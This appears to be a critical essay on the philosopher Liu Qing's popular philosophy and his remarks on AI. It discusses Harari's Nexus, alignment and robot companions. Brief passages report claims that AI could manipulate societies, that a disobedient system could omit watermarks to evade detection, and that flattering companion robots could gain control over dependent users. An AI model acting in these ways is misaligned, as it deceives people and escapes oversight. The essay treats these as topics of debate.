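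Xu was amazed that the phrase was new to anyone. His generation considered it the minimum of morality, and he took its popularity as evidence that younger Chinese believe in willpower and success but have no underlying values. A more generous explanation is that the viewers who searched for Liu Qing's phrase may have felt for years that something was wrong with their working hours but lacked a good way to put it. Liu Yong, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, said in a *China Youth Daily* discussion in October 2026 that people turn to philosophy when old ideas no longer explain their problems, because it gives them words and concepts for analysing what is happening.

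### Arguing like a lawyer

Liu had described the hazards of such a show before he joined it. In April 2020 he told Li that Rhodes, his teacher at Marquette, had taught him to distinguish two kinds of argument. Lawyers argue to win, so they look for evidence that helps their case and avoid, distort or suppress the rest. In a Socratic argument, both sides examine all the evidence to find out what is true. Liu put the international student debating tournaments of his youth in the first group. He knew something about them through a friend who was on Fudan University's team at the Singapore tournament.

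He tried to follow Rhodes in his own work. He said that ideas never mature if nobody challenges them, and like Berlin he did not much enjoy reading things he completely agreed with. He also wondered whether scholars were speaking to find the truth or to win or become famous, both of which Qipashuo openly rewarded.

The logician Liao Yanlin (2023) defends competitive debate against this sort of suspicion. Liao argues that debaters who draw their side by lot are not being dishonest, because they are not publicly claiming to believe it. They also learn to build and test arguments, and Liao thinks the wish to win drives them to find better ones. This defends debate well where judges reward good reasoning, but less well on an entertainment show, where a joke or a tearful story can beat a sound argument. As a mentor, Liu was freer than the contestants to acknowledge what the other side had got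 right, which suited his habits. But he also had to be brief and memorable, and most people who heard the phrase that made him famous did not hear the reasoning behind it.

### An interview with Xu Zhiyuan

Liu had more time to speak on the interview programme 十三邀 ("Thirteen Guests"). The journalist Xu Zhiyuan had hosted it since 2016, interviewing philosophers, film directors, singers and entrepreneurs. A viewer's notes on Douban, a Chinese review site, record what Liu said about the anxieties of young people.

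Liu said that everyone now feels some loss of control, because distant forces that people cannot understand shape their lives without their consent. His own generation could usually expect hard work to bring success, and he compared that period to a holiday. He said that young people are suffering from the end of the holiday, but that life after it is normal life. He was sympathetic to "lying flat", the refusal to compete that became a popular idea in China in 2021. So many expectations had failed that young people were asking whether they could stop competing. Liu saw this as one social imaginary weakening and another beginning to form, as had happened many times before.

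Liu was less patient with those who had concluded that only strength counts. He called social Darwinism a betrayal of Chinese civilisation and an outdated Western idea, and added that Darwin wrote about the survival of the fittest, who need not be the strongest. His appeal to Chinese civilisation is odd, given that he wrote *The Myth of Chineseness*. Chinese reformers took up social Darwinism in the 1890s, and by Liu's own reasoning about transplanted ideas, it has long been part of modern Chinese thought. His principle of equal respect gave him better grounds for rejecting social Darwinism.

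Asked about judgement, Liu said that it includes knowing that one's own standards are not completely accurate, and that people need a sense of proportion to doubt themselves without losing the ability to judge, and to judge without becoming absolutely sure of themselves. The viewer's notes begin with a remark, apparently Liu's verdict on his own career, that someone very good at drawing guide maps finds it hard to become one of the sights.

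### Critics of popular philosophy

Some readers found the *Lectures* too simple. One complained on Goodreads that it covered Western thought only superficially, and another said it explained what the thinkers believed but said little about what China might learn from them. A third felt that Liu compromised at key points and was evasive about China's rulers. Liu had written at length about liberalism in China for an academic journal in 2013, so he did have opinions on the subject. He probably left them out because he was writing for a mass market under censorship, though a short introduction to nineteen thinkers would have had little room for them anyway.

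Philosophers who have discussed the wider fashion for popular philosophy disagree about how much simplification matters. Bai Tongdong of Fudan University told *China Youth Daily* that three minutes on Nietzsche were better than three minutes of a bad short drama, but he compared such brief introductions to free supermarket samples, which don't replace a meal. Liu Yong warned that people who explain philosophy pass on their own biases. He thought a simplified concept was useful if people could apply it to new cases, just as someone who has learned what fruit is from apples can recognise a pear. Zhang Shiyu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University accepted that popularisers turn ideas into slogans, and thought this worthwhile if the slogans led people to the ideas. She worried more about audiences who idolise their teachers.

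In Sixth Tone's *Ready or Not, Here Come China’s Pop Culture Intellectuals* (2021), the editor Cai Yineng asked whether people who sell their knowledge are still public intellectuals, since paid courses shut out those who cannot afford them. Cai did not mention Liu, and conceded that intellectuals have to earn a living. But the criticism applies to Liu's Dedao course, and it is awkward for a scholar who had written about the public sphere. It is partly offset by his appearances on Qipashuo, where viewers could hear him without buying a course. Xinmin Weekly (2021) reported a different concern, that scholars who become famous chase clicks and comment on subjects they know little about. Qipashuo gave Liu the opportunity to comment outside his field, with motions on bride prices and dogs.

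Xu Jilin defended his colleague. He argued that intellectuals could no longer lecture young people from above, and had to speak to them as equals and start from young people's experience. He cited Liu on Qipashuo as one successful example. Xu did not want universities to copy the style, and he knew that internet fame follows commercial logic, but he thought scholars could accept that as long as they kept their own identity.

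Liu gave his own answer in an interview with *Jiefang Daily* in July 2026. He said philosophy is a verb and a way of life, and becomes dogma if it never collides with the real world. He therefore likes to put himself in slightly risky situations, including variety shows, where he may have to revise his views. He distinguished "hot" traffic, which briefly grabs people's attention, from "cold" traffic, which works like a seed and makes them think later. One reader of the *Lectures* recalls that Liu once asked Sandel whether he regretted giving up deeper theoretical work to write for the public. Sandel replied that educating citizens was also a philosopher's job.

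By Liu's definition, a phrase that trends for a day is hot traffic, and it becomes cold traffic only if people keep thinking about it. A few of his readers evidently did keep thinking. One said the book had given her a road map for further reading, and another came back to it after three years with a better idea of how to live with nihilism. But a reader wrote in 2024 that many schools now require pupils to read the *Lectures* so that they can cite famous thinkers in their essays, and feared that this brief exposure would be the only philosophy they ever got.

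## What he has said about artificial intelligence, to 2026

Liu was a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute from August 2023 to May 2024, while ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was becoming an everyday tool. The institute lists his interests as intellectual history, political philosophy and world politics. He used the visit to continue his work on *tianxia* and nationalism, then returned to his chair at East China Normal University.

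Chinese newspapers have since reported him speaking about AI at two events, a discussion of a bestselling book in September 2024 and a film festival dialogue in June 2026. Both events were cultural rather than technical, and the organisers probably invited him as a well-known philosopher who speaks well. He has a large audience that will listen to him on AI, though it began following him for other reasons. He may well have written about AI earlier in his annual reviews.

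### Harari and the divided internet

Liu and his colleague Xu Jilin discussed *Nexus*, a book by Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. *Modern Express*, a Nanjing newspaper, reported their conversation on 22 September 2024.

Harari argues that AI differs in kind from earlier information technology. A printing press can only pass information from one person to another, so people remain a necessary link in the network. AI can produce ideas and make decisions, and AI systems can deal with each other directly. His example is the foreign exchange market, which traded an average of $7.5 trillion a day in April 2022. He says that computers settled more than 90 per cent of that among themselves and that few people understand how the market works. He also thinks that people used language to build religions, laws and money, so a machine that masters language could manipulate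 a whole society without using force.

Liu admired the structure of Harari's *Nexus*. He called it the true third volume of a trilogy, after *Sapiens* and *Homo Deus*, because it traces one idea, the information network, through the whole of history, as *Sapiens* had done with shared stories. He thought *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which came in between, read more like a journalist's answers to urgent problems.

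Other readers distrust Harari for the same habit. In *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, the historian Daniel Immerwahr compares him to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, one that raids libraries for patterns and reduces history to bullet points. Immerwahr also asks whether such an alarming warning helps anyone avoid the danger. Liu may be more forgiving of Harari because his own annual reviews also have to compress a lot.

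Liu considered Harari's "Silicon Curtain" the most profound idea in the book. Harari expects the world to split into two digital empires with different chips, phones and software, whose people will gradually become strangers with different values. Liu explained the danger by describing the algorithms that choose what people see online. A computer has no feelings, he said, but it identifies from vast amounts of data which information works best. Hateful and inflammatory posts hold people's attention most easily, so it promotes them, which changes the balance of opinion online and speeds up polarisation.

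This explanation fits only part of the problem. Algorithms that reward anger can set users of the same platform against each other, but they did not create separate Chinese and American internets. Governments did much of that by blocking foreign sites and restricting the sale of chips, and Liu does not mention governments in his reported remarks. He also describes the computer as deciding to promote hatred. But in Harari's own examples, which include Facebook's part in ethnic violence in Myanmar in 2016, the companies had set the algorithms to keep users on the site and could have chosen a different goal.

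Liu's remarks show that he had become less hopeful about the internet since his 2013 essay on liberalism. A divided internet would also undermine his theory of how people come to question their own culture. Harari warns that AI may return people to Plato's cave, with a screen in place of the wall. Liu's version of the story depends on people seeing other caves, and the Silicon Curtain would hide those other caves. This is probably why the idea of a Silicon Curtain struck him so strongly, though the newspaper does not report him making the connection.

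### Safety and regulation

Harari would let companies continue their research but stop them from releasing more revolutionary AI tools to the public too quickly, and he would welcome regulation even if it slowed the technology down. He compares AI developers to carmakers, who spend much of their research budget on safety. He also suggests that online videos carry labels, like those on junk food, showing the percentage of hatred and anger in each. He calls the present an "Oppenheimer moment" and gives humanity three to five years to decide its fate, a period that by his count could end as early as 2027.

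*Modern Express* reports that Liu and Xu Jilin both valued Harari's book as a warning and thought the threat from AI might be more serious than people imagine. The newspaper does not report how likely Liu thinks a catastrophe is, or what he thinks of any of Harari's remedies.

Xu Jilin divided the debate into two camps, accelerationists and supporters of "alignment", and placed Harari in the second because Harari wants technology to conform to human civilisation. (AI researchers usually use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean getting a system to act as people intend.) Xu also saw a weakness in laws that require a watermark on everything AI produces. A system that had stopped obeying people could leave out the watermark, and nobody could tell its output from authentic material.

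Xu Yingjin, another Shanghai philosopher, has worked on alignment in much more detail. His paper *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, on the challenge that alignment poses to the Chinese language model DeepSeek, starts from the fact that groups of people disagree about values, so there is no single pattern of human behaviour for a machine to match. He wants an AI system to keep the prior assumptions that reflect cultural diversity and filter out harmful biases. He defines a bias as an assumption that an agent stubbornly keeps despite striking counterexamples, and argues that models like DeepSeek cannot find the right balance because their design rests on a mistaken, behaviourist view of the mind. This last claim is doubtful, since chatbots often give up an assertion when a user produces a counterexample, sometimes too easily.

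Xu Yingjin starts from the same point as Liu's political theory. Liu's answer to disagreement among citizens is a state that shows them equal respect and does not favour one way of life. A liberal could ask the same of a machine that advises millions of people. The machine would then face the conflict that Liu left unresolved in his theory, between staying neutral and responding to people's need for meaning.

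### Robot partners

Liu's most developed argument about AI concerns love. Harari had warned that machines that master language can form close bonds with people and use those bonds to influence them. Liu began with the disillusionment with love he sees in modern people, which he had already discussed in his lectures on marriage. He accepted that a robot partner could meet some emotional needs but denied that it could replace real love. He called such a partner a *pingti* (平替), a shopper's word for a cheaper product that works much like an expensive one.

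Liu reasons that people want praise, care and sometimes even obedience from a lover, but that these are valuable only as recognition from someone with free will, who could have withheld them. He illustrates this with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's account of master and slave. The slave acknowledges the master completely, but the acknowledgement is worthless because the master cannot know whether it is sincere or comes only from the slave's position. The same would apply to a robot built to please its owner.

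This is a good argument against the idea that a perfectly agreeable partner would be a perfect one, but it may not apply to every machine. A developer could build a companion that argues, refuses requests or ends the relationship, and chatbots already refuse some requests. Liu could reply that the developer would have designed the refusals too. But nature and upbringing shape people's affections without their consent, and few people choose whom they fall in love with. He would need to explain why a person's love counts as free when a machine's does not. Perhaps the difference is that people can reflect on their feelings and still decide to leave, but it is unclear whether a machine could ever do the same.

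The comparison with a slave is also awkward. A slave is a person whose freedom someone has taken away, so the master could in principle free him and find out what he really thinks. If a robot has no mind, there is nobody to free, and its praise is empty for a simpler reason than Hegel's. If it does have a mind, its owner has enslaved it, which is much worse than buying a poor substitute for love. *Falling in Love with Machines* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, connects the two questions by asking whether AI systems deserve rights.

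Liu's argument therefore depends on what kind of thing an AI system is. The philosopher Herman Cappelen, interviewed for *Can you fall in love with AI?* (HKUCDS, University of Hong Kong, 2024), asks whether AI has beliefs, desires or goals, and whether it even wants to answer people's questions. Liu comes closest to answering when he says that computers have no feelings but know what works. He was talking about recommendation algorithms, so we can't infer from it whether he thinks language models understand what they write.

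Liu had said that a machine's affection would lack value without free will, not that a machine would be unable to talk like a lover. By late 2026 AI models could hold long and fluent conversations and carry out complicated work on their own, but no test of ability shows whether a machine has free will, so better technology cannot settle the matter either.

People can fall in love with machines whether or not the machines love them back. The APA essay describes a 15-year-old girl who had met Aura, a robot at the Las Vegas Sphere that remembers visitors' names, and thought of it as her friend. Her 12-year-old brother was sure that people would fall in love with machines, and according to the essay, they already do. Liu can accept all this, since he expects robots to satisfy some needs. His argument implies that such people are missing free recognition, but someone who has been badly hurt may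 decide that reliable kindness is worth more.

Xu Jilin used the same passage of Hegel to make a different point. He compared intimacy to opening a blind box, a toy sold in a sealed package that hides which one is inside. In his view, mystery produces love, and people drift apart when they come to know each other well. He argued that a robot always says what its owner wants to hear, so the owner is really attached to a slave, and that the robot gains control once the owner cannot live without it.

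Mystery is a weaker test than Liu's test of free will, because a machine could be unpredictable without being free. But Xu Jilin's warning about dependence is more useful in practice than Liu's argument. It applies even if the machine has no mind, and it is closer to what worried Harari, because a robot's flattery can influence people even if it is worthless as recognition.

### The Shanghai film festival, 2026

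In June 2026 Liu appeared at the 28th Shanghai International Film Festival with Wang Changtian, chairman of the film company Enlight Media. The organisers asked them what cinema can be rooted in once AI begins to make dreams. The Paper, a Shanghai news site, described a lively exchange about technology, human nature and the future of film, and said in its headline that people are still the "most valuable" thing in the age of AI.

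The headline does not attribute the phrase to either man, and the phrase is hard to reconcile with the line from Kant that had made Liu famous. The Chinese word, 值钱, means "worth money". Kant distinguished between things that have a price, which something else can replace, and people, who have a dignity that nothing can replace. If people matter to the film industry because they are its most valuable asset, they will matter less once a machine does the work more cheaply. In Kant's view, people's worth does not depend on what they can produce, so a screenwriter who lost a job to a machine would still have a claim to decent treatment.

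Liu was also on the festival's documentary jury, which had to choose among five films, all world premieres. He told *Jiefang Daily* in July that one of them, *Don't Worry, Dad!*, had brought him to tears on the first day. It follows a visually impaired young musician who goes abroad to study and wants to live independently, while his father, who has come along to help, finds it hard to let him. Liu had previously been a juror at the FIRST youth film festival and sat on the academic committee of Shanghai's museum of contemporary art.

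Liu explained that he first watches a film as an ordinary viewer, without applying a philosophical framework, and lets himself feel it. He then considers what the director intended and whether the film achieved it, and only afterwards interprets it in his own terms. He was not talking about AI, but the method suggests where he might find a difference between human and machine work. The first step would not reveal a difference, because an AI-generated film could also make him cry. The second would at least raise the question of whose intention he was looking for, although a director who used AI for the images would still have an intention.

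Liu's remarks on documentaries give a firmer answer to the organisers' question. When the interviewer mentioned that people compare the cinema to Plato's cave, Liu replied that many documentary makers want people around the world to see one another and discover what they have in common. On this view, the screen that Harari feared as a new cave wall can show people how others live. But it can do so only if the life on the screen is real, which rules out an AI-generated film about an invented musician and his father, however convincing it looked. Fiction has never had to show real lives, so Liu's defence of documentaries does not help the makers of feature films, who have more to fear from AI.
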